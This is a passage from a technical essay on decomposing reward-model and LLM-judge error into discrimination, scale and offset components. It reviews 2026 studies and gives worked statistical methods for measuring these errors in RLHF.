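The reward model with the right levels has a good pooled correlation, but its scores don't distinguish good answers to a question from bad ones. Its squared error is 2.5, half from discrimination and half from scale. On the sky question, best-of-4 with this model picks an answer with a gold reward of 1, while a random pick would average 1.5.

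The model with swapped levels has a squared error of 16, all of it between prompts, and best-of-4 always returns the best answer. However, using the model to select the top four of all eight answers would return the worst four. Applying Murphy's identity to the eight scores together would hide the cause of the error, because both overall averages are 3.5 and the offset is therefore zero. The error then splits into 3.8 for discrimination and 12.2 for scale.

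The pooled correlation is a weighted sum of two correlations. If b_f and b_g are the shares of the variance in scores and gold rewards that lie between prompts, then

pooled r = √(b_f b_g) × r between + √((1 − b_f)(1 − b_g)) × r within

The between-prompt correlation compares the prompts' averages, and the within-prompt correlation compares each answer's distance from its prompt's average.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a real case in which the pooled and within-prompt correlations differ widely. GPT-5 graded four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. Its grades had a pooled correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores but only 0.27 within prompts. About 74 percent of the variance in the grades and 81 percent of that in the reference scores lay between prompts, so the formula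 weights the between-prompt correlation by 0.77 and the within-prompt correlation by 0.22. Ranking within prompts contributed only 0.06 of the 0.47, so a judge that ordered the answers to each prompt at random could still have reached 0.41.

Picking the answer with the highest grade achieved 21 percent of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have brought. The figure was low partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades and gave both answers the same grade in two thirds of the pairs. Landesberg also tested GPT-5 on a separate set of 7,000 pairs. It achieved 61 percent of the possible improvement when it compared the two answers side by side, and 21 percent when it graded them separately. Some very easy pairs in this set inflate both figures, but the gap suggests that GPT-5 could often detect a difference that its grades did not reflect.

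*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports an experiment that shows the opposite case. It trained small reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. One version learned each prompt's average rating as well as the differences between its answers, while another learned only the differences. With 1.7 billion parameters, the differences-only version ranked slightly more pairs correctly within prompts, 76.1 percent against 75.3. But when each version selected the top 30 percent of answers across 1,123 new prompts, the answers selected by the differences-only version were rated 0.12 points lower on average. A control version that learned averages from the wrong prompts did about as badly, so the benefit depended on the averages being correct. The results were similar with 0.6 billion parameters.

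In practice, reward models trained on pairs also learn something about levels. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six existing reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt. This left every within-prompt ranking unchanged but lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drop was largest for a model trained on preference pairs. A network computes all its scores from shared features of the text, and signs of a good answer to one question probably recur in good answers to others.

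### From correlation to ranking accuracy

Reward model benchmarks usually report ranking accuracy, but Murphy's identity uses correlation. A formula relates the two measures when scores and gold rewards are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does every weighted sum of them.

Take two random answers to the same prompt. Let U be the difference between their scores and W the difference between their gold rewards. U and W have the same correlation r as the scores and gold rewards themselves, and the reward model orders the pair correctly when U and W have the same sign. According to a result that W. F. Sheppard published in 1899, both are positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). Both are negative equally often, so

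ranking accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives this derivation for scores and true values. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) uses the same formula for the chance that a person's noisy comparison matches the true order.

| Correlation | Ranking accuracy | Share of gold variance left after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 59% | 93% |
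| 0.50 | 67% | 75% |
| 0.71 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 36% |
| 0.90 | 86% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 10% |

The last column is 1 − r², the discrimination term as a share of the variance in gold rewards. It falls faster than accuracy rises. Going from 67 to 80 percent accuracy halves the error that recalibration cannot remove.

The formula also relates correlation to best-of-n. Under the same assumption, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* shows that the answer with the highest score has an expected gold reward of

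mean g + r × s_g × (expected maximum of n standard normal draws)

A perfect reward model has r = 1, so an imperfect one captures a share r of the possible improvement. Landesberg's judge had a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, so it should have captured 27 percent, but it captured 21 percent.

Converting a published accuracy into a correlation gives only a rough estimate, because real scores depart from the assumption in several ways. Ties alone can change the accuracy considerably. The formula predicts 59 percent for Landesberg's judge. The judge ordered 68 percent of pairs correctly when it gave the two answers different grades, but its accuracy is 55 percent if ties are included and each counts as half right. Benchmarks also tend to contain more pairs with a clear difference in quality than a random sample would, which raises accuracy above what the formula predicts.

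### Why a length bonus is not an offset

Many reward models give extra points for length, flattery or confident phrasing. These bonuses inflate scores, but they can vary between answers to the same prompt, since those answers differ in length, for example. They are therefore not offsets in the sense used here, because an offset is the same for every answer to a prompt.

Suppose a reward model adds 1.5 points per 100 words to the gold reward. The brief, correct explanation of the blue sky has 60 words and a gold reward of 3, so it scores 3.9. The version with compliments has 160 words and a gold reward of 2, so it scores 4.4 and outscores the better answer. If answers to this prompt average 100 words, the average bonus of 1.5 points is an offset. Each answer's difference from that average, −0.6 for the brief answer and +0.9 for the long one, is an error within the prompt.

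How much this remainder harms the ranking depends on whether longer answers are better. If gold reward rises linearly with length, the bonus only stretches the scores and is a pure scale error. If length is unrelated to quality and the bonus varies as much as the gold reward, the correlation between score and gold reward drops to 0.71, and ranking accuracy is 75 percent under the normal formula. By Murphy's identity, half of the resulting error is discrimination error and half is scale error. Halving the scores' distances from their average removes the scale half. Removing the discrimination half requires correcting each score for the length of its answer, which is not recalibration because it changes the order of answers.

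A bonus can also look like an offset on one set of answers but distort the ranking on another. If all the test answers are about 100 words long, a length bonus adds almost the same amount to each score. The ranking error appears once the policy starts to produce longer answers.

Lamparth and colleagues show that removing one bonus from a reward may expose others. In their setting, a policy gives a single answer to each prompt. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the best policy, but correcting for length changes which answers the policy favors. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters and subtracted points for each token. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and did worse on open-ended factual questions, neither of which happened without the penalty. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish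 a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find such preferences without a list of suspect features. The method splits the score gap between two answers into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the answers, and a prompt-related part. To find the prompt-free part, it computes the gap under many prompts, then searches for the number that, when subtracted from every gap, makes the average predicted preference 50 percent. If a long answer leads a short one by 3 points under one prompt and by 1 point under another equally likely prompt, the prompt-free gap is 2 and the prompt-related gaps are +1 and −1.

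Mao and colleagues observed that when they swapped in unrelated prompts, an existing reward model's score gaps stayed centered on their original values. They therefore train first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap. In one test, the preferred answer was the longer one in 80 percent of the training pairs. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, was 50.6 percent with ordinary training and 55.8 percent with their method. In another test, they added reversed pairs whose prompts asked for the shortest or longest possible answer. Adding them lowered accuracy with ordinary training from 52.0 to 46.4 percent, but their method reached 51.6 percent.

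This method splits the reward rather than its error. It doesn't use a gold reward, so it cannot show whether a prompt-free preference is mistaken. For example, a preference for clear sentences may be right under almost any prompt. The method also uses reward differences between answers to the same prompt, where the offset cancels out. Mao and colleagues note that the two parts may not simply add together in every reward model, and they do not use the prompt-related part as a score.

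### Distances that ignore scale and offset

Reinforcement learning researchers have also looked for a single number that measures how much two reward functions differ. Squared distance is a bad choice because it can be large between a reward function and its double, which rank policies the same way. It can also be tiny between a reward function and its negative if their values are near zero, even though they favor opposite policies.

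Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. They designed it for tasks with many steps, such as steering a robot, where one can add certain rewards along the way without changing which policy is best. EPIC first cancels these additions by subtracting averages. It then computes

distance = √((1 − r)/2)

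where r is the correlation between the two adjusted reward functions. For a language model that gives one answer per prompt, there are no later steps, and the adjustment reduces to subtracting each prompt's average score. EPIC is then a function of the within-prompt correlation alone. In the sky and tides example, the model with swapped levels has a distance of 0 from the gold reward and the one with random order a distance of 0.71.

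Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between a learned reward function and the true one limits how much true reward a policy loses by optimizing the learned one. The limit also depends on how much more often the optimized policies reach a situation than it occurs in the data used to compute the distance. This ratio grows when training moves a policy toward answers that are rare in that data, so a small distance on the base policy's answers guarantees little about a policy that has moved far from them.

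*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) refined the approach with a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison. Each one takes two reward functions, removes the additions that leave the order of policies unchanged, divides each result by its overall size, and measures the distance between them. The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions order all policies in the same way. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, whereas Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives neither when the loss is measured relative to the range of rewards that policies can achieve. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

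Both distances suit a reward function that someone will optimize freely. They are less suited to RLHF with a fixed KL penalty, where doubling the scores changes the policy. Because they discard scale, they cannot be used to judge how much scale error matters.

### How far researchers have applied the split

No published study appears to have applied the full three-part split to a reward model and tracked the parts through training, though several come close. *Poolwise* separates within-prompt from between-prompt error but does not divide the within-prompt part into discrimination and scale. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares language model judges with human ratings and reports correlation and average bias, but no measure of spread. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) splits squared error into mean, spread and correlation, using the same grouping as Gupta and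 colleagues, but it does this for networks that predict numerical values, not for a reward model during RLHF.

Landesberg's published figures are enough to calculate discrimination and scale error within prompts for one judge, GPT-5. Besides the correlation of 0.27, he reports that the judge's grade rose by only 0.18 points on average for each point of reference score within a prompt. This slope equals r s_f / s_g, so the spread of the grades was 0.67 times that of the reference scores. A spread of 0.27 times that of the reference scores would have minimized squared error. As shares of the within-prompt variance in reference scores, discrimination error is 0.93 and scale error is 0.17. Their sum is 1.09, slightly worse than giving every answer to a prompt the same grade. Recalibration would lower this to 0.93, so most of the judge's within-prompt error came from poor discrimination. Landesberg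 tested a fixed judge without training a policy against it, so the calculation does not show how the two errors would change as a policy learned to raise its grades.

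## Measuring the three components on real scorers

In Landesberg's data, GPT-5 acted as a judge, a general language model prompted to grade answers. Most published audits of automated scores also concern judges. Of five audits from 2026 that bear on order, spread and level, four tested judges and one tested reward models trained on preferences. None of the five trained a policy with reinforcement learning against the scores it audited. Judges are still relevant to training because some developers use their grades as rewards, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) points out.

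### Judges with too much spread

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Each model graded 5,717 answers to questions about images on a scale of 1 to 5, and one person graded each answer on the same scale. The questions came from 14 types of task, such as reading charts and assessing the look of a picture.

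Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest correlation with the human grades and almost no offset, but also the largest average error of the three judges. The published figures include each judge's average error at every human grade, which is enough to calculate the spread of that judge's grades and apply Murphy's identity.

| Judge | Correlation | Standard deviation of grades | Discrimination | Scale | Offset | Squared error |
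|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 1.98 |
| Phi-4 | 0.30 | 1.08 | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 1.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 1.61 | 1.28 | 1.05 | 0.00 | 2.34 |

The human grades had a standard deviation of 1.27, so giving every answer the average human grade would have produced a squared error of 1.62. All three judges had larger errors. Gemini's grades had a standard deviation of 1.61, nearly three times the 0.59 that would minimize its error given its correlation with the human grades. Recalibration would cut its error to 1.28 and move it from last place to first. These figures pool all 14 tasks, so they mix errors within a task with errors between tasks.

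Any imperfect judge appears to compress grades toward the middle when answers are grouped by human grade. Kumar and colleagues group them this way and describe such compression, which looks like the opposite fault. LLaVA-Critic's grades were 1.73 points too high on answers that the human graded 1, and 0.74 too low on answers that the human graded 5. A judge with the ideal spread and Gemini's correlation with the human grades would raise its grade by only 0.21 points for each extra point of human grade. Gemini raised its grade by 0.58, so by this test its grades were too spread out.

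The claim in the paper's title is based on another measurement, conformal prediction, which uses half of the human grades to learn how far predictions based on the judge's output tend to miss. It then gives each new prediction an interval that should contain the human grade 90 percent of the time. LLaVA-Critic had its highest correlation, 0.51, on chart questions, but the intervals there were 3.08 points wide on a scale that spans only 4 points. On WIT, a set of images and text from Wikipedia, the correlation was 0.16 and the intervals were narrower, at 2.38 points. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a judge can order answers correctly and still give unreliable grades.

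However, wide intervals are weak evidence of scale error or offset, because the method uses human grades to learn how to translate the judge's output, which already corrects most of both. The remaining error is mainly the discrimination term, s_g²(1 − r²), which is large if the correlation is low or the human grades vary a lot. A correlation of 0.51 leaves 74 percent of the variance in human grades unexplained, and a correlation of 0.16 leaves 97 percent. The narrower intervals on WIT therefore suggest that its human grades varied less.

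A language model that judged computer code also spread its ratings more widely than a human did. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) studied code from a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from a compiled program but cannot restore most of the original names. One language model rewrote the code to make it more readable, and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated both versions for usefulness from 1 to 5. A volunteer who did not know the study's hypotheses rated 20 of the pairs.

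| Rater | Raw code | Rewritten code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Language model | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77, and both raters nearly always preferred the rewritten code. But the judge's gap between the two versions was 2.8 times the human's. If the human was right, a study relying on this judge would pick the correct winner but overstate the improvement almost threefold. The evidence is thin because it comes from one person without experience in reverse engineering, and Asjad treats it as a disagreement rather than proof of judge error. Most of the disagreement concerned the raw code. With only two versions to compare, we can't tell from the averages whether the judge stretched the whole scale or was biased against raw code in particular.

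### Judges that differ mostly in level

Language models that mark essays can differ more in offset than in ranking ability. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks ranged from 189 points below the human average to 30 points above it.

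The human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 points, which lets us split the errors of the most lenient and most severe judges into ranking ability, scale and offset.

| Judge | Correlation | Average minus human average | Discrimination | Scale | Offset | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +30 | 24,200 | 8,400 | 900 | 33,500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −189 | 23,200 | about 0 | 35,700 | 59,000 |

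Llama's raw error is clearly lower than Sonnet's. Without each judge's average offset, Sonnet has the lower error, about 23,300 against Llama's 32,600, because Llama's scores vary about twice as much as they should given its correlation. Fully recalibrating both judges would make their errors almost equal.

Sunkavalli tested whether offsets change how judges rank on quadratically weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offsets on half of the essays and subtracted them on the other half. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, far below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. Offsets could still affect such comparisons, because the test could only have detected reversals above roughly 0.11.

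At a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all essays earned a pass from human markers but a fail from Amazon's Nova Lite. Subtracting an offset estimated from 100 human-marked essays reduced this to 10 percent, but another 16 percent then passed when they should have failed.

The offset also varied with essay quality. On average, the judges marked the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this comes from errors in the human marks, since the essays with the highest marks include some that were marked too high by chance. Sunkavalli checked for this on English essays that two people had marked, grouping the essays by the first person's mark and comparing the judges with the second person. The pattern remained in two of four sets of essays, disappeared in one and reversed in the other. This method removes the effect of those chance errors, but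 even a judge with the ideal spread would still show some compression, because the essays are grouped by human mark.

Rao and Callison-Burch found low marks across a wider range of material. They gave 5,003 combinations of a text and a grading criterion to three language model judges and two "decision models", which return probabilities for the permitted answers without writing text. Seven of the nine datasets used ordered levels, and on six of those, all three language models and one decision model, Jev, rated texts lower on average than the human raters did.

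Some of that offset may come from the human labels, which the researchers made by averaging the raters' levels and rounding halves up. On a dataset of learner essays, 46.8 percent of the averages lay exactly halfway between two levels, so rounding alone raised the average label by about 0.23 of a level. Keeping the unrounded averages would avoid this when measuring an offset. Rao and Callison-Burch also note that raters may have followed unwritten conventions, in which case the judges never had access to the standard the raters applied.

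### Calibration of trained reward models

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested whether the confidence of the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard matched their accuracy. The benchmark mostly requires a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. The researchers left out a category with several correct answers, as well as two models whose scores do not translate into probabilities.

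The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two answers, turns scores into the chance that each answer is the best:

P(answer i is best) = e^(r_i) / (sum of e^(r_j) over all the answers)

The gold rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four blue sky answers give chances of 64, 24, 9 and 3 percent. Doubling the gaps between the rewards raises the first chance to 86 percent, while adding a constant to all four rewards leaves the chances unchanged. Calibration in this sense depends on scale but not on offset. The published formula divides the rewards themselves, which works only if "reward" means a positive quantity such as e^r rather than an ordinary Bradley–Terry score.

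Thies and colleagues sorted these probabilities into ten bins and compared the average probability in each bin with the share of answers that were correct. The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is the expected calibration error. Reward models with a low calibration error tended to be accurate, but ranking the models by calibration error did not give exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The association was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, where a small slip can make an answer completely wrong.

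This association can arise even if accurate reward models have not learned a better scale. Suppose two reward models assign an average probability of 80 percent to the answer they score higher, but one is right 80 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. The second has a calibration error of about 20 points because it ranks answers worse. The spread of scores needed for good calibration shrinks as ranking gets worse, so calibration error partly measures accuracy too. Calibration error also ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so it cannot distinguish scores that are too far apart from scores that are too close together. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on fine-tuned language models to future work.

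### Collecting answers and gold ratings

To split a reward model's error for a particular training run, a developer needs answers from the policy about to be trained. Benchmark answers come from other models, so Razin and colleagues report accuracy on the policy's own answers separately.

A workable design might be to sample eight answers to each of 200 training prompts, with the same settings as in training. Two people then independently rate every answer on a fixed scale without seeing the reward model's score, which gives 3,200 ratings in total.

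A second language model is a poor substitute for the second person, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at Jev's most confident errors and found that the language model judges repeated 96 percent of them, whereas independent errors would have coincided about half the time. Agreement between two such judges would make their ratings look more reliable than they are.

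The next step is to subtract each prompt's average score from its scores and its average rating from its ratings. Murphy's identity, applied to the remaining differences pooled over all prompts, splits the within-prompt error into discrimination and scale. To estimate the variances, one divides by the number of answers per prompt minus one, because the averages are computed from the same few answers.

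Calculating a separate correlation for every prompt and averaging the results is misleading when each prompt has only a few answers. With two answers per prompt, the correlation is always 1 or −1 unless there is a tie, so the discrimination error appears to be zero. With four answers, even random scores have an average squared correlation of one third if scores and ratings are normally distributed. A single pooled estimate avoids this problem. Repeating the calculation for larger groups, such as all the arithmetic prompts and all the requests for poems, can show whether the scale differs between kinds of prompt.

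A prompt's offset is its average score minus its average rating. These offsets vary between prompts partly by chance, because an average over eight answers only approximates the prompt's true average. Dividing the variance of the individual errors within prompts by eight estimates this chance variance, which is then subtracted from the variance of the offsets.

Spread and offset are meaningful only if scores and ratings share a unit. A reward model trained to predict ratings already uses the raters' unit, but with Bradley–Terry scores the developer must first work out how many rating points correspond to one point of score, for example by having the same raters also choose between pairs of answers. Correlation and ranking accuracy can be calculated without this conversion.

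If the scorer is a judge, ranking accuracy also needs a rule for ties. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three language models scored 15,406 answers using several scoring formats. On a scale of 0 to 100, the judges often gave multiples of five, so the scale distinguished answers only about as well as 7 to 12 equally used levels would. When the judges could only accept or reject, several answers shared the top score on 77 or 78 percent of prompts, so selecting the best answer would have meant picking among them at random.

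The choice of rank correlation can hide a judge's failure to separate answers. If the correct order is a, b, c, and a judge accepts a and b but rejects c, Kendall's tau-b, which adjusts for ties, is 0.82. Kendall's tau-a, which gives no credit for a tied pair, is 0.67. Among the formats Gondara and colleagues tested, accept-or-reject came first by tau-b for two of the three judges and last by tau-a for two. Ranking accuracy that counts each tie as half right follows the same logic as tau-a, since a coin toss between tied answers succeeds half the time.

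### Correcting for noisy ratings

Human ratings contain noise, which makes a reward model look worse at ranking than it is. Suppose each rating equals the gold reward plus an error that is unrelated to both the gold reward and the score. The error adds to the variance of the ratings but not to their covariance with the scores, so

observed r = true r × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from the gold reward. If two raters are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the correlation between their ratings estimates reliability.

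For example, if two raters' ratings correlate at 0.64 within prompts and the reward model's scores correlate at 0.5 with one rater's ratings, the true correlation is 0.5 / √0.64 = 0.625. Averaging the two raters' ratings would raise the reliability to 2 × 0.64 / (1 + 0.64) = 0.78, so the correction would be smaller.

Noise in the ratings affects only the discrimination term of Murphy's identity. If the ratings in this example have a standard deviation of 1.2, the gold reward's standard deviation is 1.2 × √0.64 = 0.96. The ideal spread of the scores is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 from the raw figures and 0.625 × 0.96 = 0.6 from the corrected ones. The scale error therefore needs no correction, and neither does the offset if the raters' errors average zero. The discrimination error falls from 1.08 to 0.56, because 0.52 of the original figure was variance in the raters' errors.

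On one set of English essays in Sunkavalli's data, the best judge's marks had a correlation of 0.69 with a human rater's, while a second human's had a correlation of 0.62. That alone doesn't show the judge is better than a human. If the two humans were equally reliable, each had a reliability of 0.62, and even a perfect marker's correlation with either of them would be only √0.62 = 0.79. Corrected for the rater's unreliability, the judge's correlation is 0.69 / 0.79 = 0.88. This figure is slightly inflated because the judge was the best of 11 on that set.

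The reliability used to correct a correlation has to be computed the same way as the correlation, either over all prompts or within prompts. Suppose the raters' errors have a variance of 0.25. If the gold reward has a variance of 1 over all prompts and 0.25 within a prompt, the reliability is 0.8 overall but only 0.5 within prompts. Using the overall figure for a within-prompt correlation would correct too little for the raters' noise.

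The correction also misses errors that raters share. If both raters overrate confident answers, the correction includes that bias in the gold reward. Having one person rate the same answer twice has a similar weakness, because that person's quirks can affect both ratings. In Asjad's study, the volunteer's repeated ratings had a rank correlation of 0.80, and correcting for this would raise the judge's 0.77 to about 0.86. But the reliability estimate comes from only four repeated pairs, so the corrected figure is little more than a guess.

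### Confidence intervals

Errors on answers to the same prompt are correlated, so 1,600 answers to 200 prompts provide less information than 1,600 answers to different prompts. A confidence interval that ignores this is too narrow. Suppose the offset varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, and errors on individual answers vary around their prompt's offset with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the overall offset is then √(1/200 + 1/1600) = 0.075. Treating all the answers as independent would give 0.035.

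The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts. Each round draws 200 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the answers and ratings that belong to each, and recalculates every component, including the reliability and the noise correction. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of each component's results form its interval. Sunkavalli resampled whole essays this way and got an interval of 212 to 226 points for the 219-point range in severity.

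By the same arithmetic, extra ratings are more useful on new prompts than on more answers to the existing ones. Doubling the answers per prompt from 8 to 16 would lower the standard error only from 0.075 to 0.073, whereas doubling the number of prompts would lower it to 0.053.

An overall offset takes few ratings to estimate. In Sunkavalli's data, the judges' root mean squared error was 191 points before correction. Subtracting an offset estimated from 10 human-marked essays reduced it to 167, and 100 essays reduced it to 160. A straight-line recalibration, which also corrects the scale, reduced it to 154 with 100 essays, but the improvement over the offset alone was too small to distinguish from chance. A more flexible method, which matched the whole distribution of marks, did worse, at 178, because it overfitted the small sample.

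### When only pairwise labels exist

Preference datasets without ratings still allow a test of scale. One takes pairs that the reward model did not see in training and fits a logistic regression of the label on the difference in score:

P(labeler prefers a to b) = sigmoid(slope × (r(a) − r(b)))

A slope of 1 means that score differences match labelers' choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too far apart, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close together. For example, if a reward model scores the first answer 2 points higher in every pair, the formula predicts that labelers will choose it 88 percent of the time. If they choose it only 73 percent of the time, the difference should be 1 point, so the slope is 0.5 and multiplying all scores by 0.5 corrects the scale. Unlike the expected calibration error, the slope shows the direction of the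 error and doesn't require bins.

The reward model training loss then splits in the way Gneiting and Resin recommend. In this example, the average loss is 0.67 with the original scores, 0.58 with the rescaled scores, and 0.69 with a prediction of 50 percent for every pair. Miscalibration accounts for 0.67 − 0.58 = 0.09 (0.08 using the unrounded losses), and discrimination accounts for 0.69 − 0.58 = 0.11.

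A low slope has several possible causes. Training may have stretched the scores, or the labelers in the test may be less consistent than those who produced the training data. Poor ranking also lowers the slope. If a reward model's scores were pure noise, the slope would be 0 whatever their spread. The slope therefore needs to be read alongside ranking accuracy. A reward model with a slope of 0.5 and high accuracy mainly needs rescaling, while one with the same slope and an accuracy near 50 percent needs scores that better reflect the quality of the answers.

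The regression can also include an intercept, which measures a preference for whichever answer appears first. This matters if a language model supplies the labels. Gondara and colleagues had judges compare an answer with itself, where the only correct verdict is a tie. One judge, a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, declared a tie only 42 percent of the time and otherwise tended to favor the first position. Showing every pair in both orders removes this error from the average.

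Since the offset cancels within each pair, measuring it requires other data. Labelers can rate some answers on an absolute scale, or compare answers with anchors, which are reference answers with a known gold reward. If labelers prefer an answer to its anchor 73 percent of the time, its gold reward is 1 point above the anchor's in Bradley–Terry units. Each prompt needs at least one anchor, and the anchors' values have to come from absolute ratings or from comparisons across prompts.

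### Testing whether two reward models differ in one component

A developer choosing between two reward models can use the tests by Dimitriadis and Puke to check whether one ranks answers better or only scored higher in the sample by chance.

Comparing two reward models starts with recalibrating each one's scores with a straight line. The difference in discrimination is the average, over all answers, of the difference between the two models' squared errors after recalibration. The difference in miscalibration is the difference in how much recalibration lowered each model's squared error. Subtracting each prompt's averages from the scores and the gold rewards removes the offset, so miscalibration then consists of scale error alone.

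Dividing the average difference by its standard error gives an ordinary test statistic. Dimitriadis and Puke prove that estimating the two lines adds nothing to that standard error in large samples. Their proof requires the component being tested to be nonzero for both reward models. For example, a perfectly calibrated reward model has zero miscalibration. Its estimated miscalibration cannot fall below zero, so the estimate does not follow a bell curve and the ordinary test does not apply.

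They handle this case by also testing whether each reward model's component is zero. The final p-value is the larger of the p-value for the difference and twice the smaller p-value from the tests for zero. Suppose the difference has a p-value of 0.03. If the tests for zero give 0.30 and 0.40, the final value is 0.60, because both reward models may be perfectly calibrated. If one of them gives 0.001, the final value stays at 0.03. The method is cautious and will miss some real differences.

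Testing one component can still detect a difference that is not clear from the total error. Dimitriadis and Puke compared professional forecasts of American inflation with forecasts from a consumer survey. The professionals had a lower total error, but differences of this kind are typically too small to rule out chance. The two groups were about equally well calibrated, and the professionals were significantly better at discrimination. Differences in calibration had added noise to the comparison of total errors.

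Their standard errors allow for data in which one month resembles the next. Answers are grouped by prompt instead, so a developer would have to average the differences within each prompt before calculating the standard error, or resample whole prompts as in the bootstrap.

### Measuring again as the policy changes

All these estimates describe a reward model on the answers of one policy, so they can change as the policy is trained even if the reward model does not.

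Suppose the scores equal the gold reward plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 0.75. For the base policy's answers to a prompt, the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1. After some training, the policy has stopped giving its worst answers, and this standard deviation has fallen to 0.5.

| | Base policy | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of gold rewards | 1 | 0.5 |
| Spread of scores | 1.25 | 0.90 |
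| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Ranking accuracy (normal formula) | 80% | 69% |
| Ideal multiplier for the scores | 0.64 | 0.31 |

The error in each score is as large as before, but the differences in quality the reward model has to detect are now smaller. A multiplier fitted to the base policy's answers would now leave the scores twice as far apart as they should be. For the same reason, high accuracy on varied benchmark answers is a poor guide to accuracy late in training.

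Training can also change the errors, because the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates, such as long answers. The developer cannot detect these changes from ratings of the base policy's answers, so they have to sample new answers at several points in training and have people rate them.

If a hosted language model supplies the gold ratings, its standard may shift between two measurements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same ENEM essays an average mark 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Having the judge rate a fixed set of answers again at each measurement can reveal such shifts. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of five version changes at least 86 percent of the time, but detecting the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100.

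## What theory says each component does to training

The RLHF objective has an exact solution. If a policy could assign any probabilities at all, the one with the best balance between score and KL divergence would be

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(f(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the base policy, f is the reward model's score, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends exponentially on its score. A real training run only approximates this policy, but the formula shows which policy training moves toward and how each kind of error changes it.

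Suppose the base policy gives each of the four answers about the blue sky 25 percent of the time, and β is 1. The table shows the policies that result from the gold reward and the three faulty reward models.

| Trained on | A | B | C | D | KL | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% | 0.44 | 2.49 |
| Wrong order | 24% | 64% | 9% | 3% | 0.44 | 2.09 |
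| Wrong spread | 86% | 12% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.93 | 2.84 |
| Wrong level | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% | 0.44 | 2.49 |

### Offsets cancel

The reward model with the wrong level produces exactly the same policy as the gold reward. Adding a constant c to every score for a prompt multiplies both each answer's factor and Z(x) by exp(c/β), so the change cancels. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* states this as a lemma, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proves it for a wider family of penalties than KL, provided the base policy gives every answer nonzero probability.

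Between-prompt error therefore has no effect on the ideal policy. The reward model that swapped the levels of the sky and tides answers had a squared error of 16, all of it between prompts, but training on that model leads to the same policy as training on the gold reward.

The same cancellation happens in the individual training steps. A policy gradient method multiplies each answer's advantage by the gradient of its log probability. In RLOO, an offset of 2 raises both the best answer's score, from 3 to 5, and its baseline, from 1 to 3, so its advantage is still 2. PPO's baseline network has to learn the offset, and until it does, the offset makes the updates noisier. It does not push them in a wrong direction on average, because the probabilities of all answers have to add up to 1, so an equal bonus for every answer cannot make them all more likely.

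### Scale acts like the KL penalty

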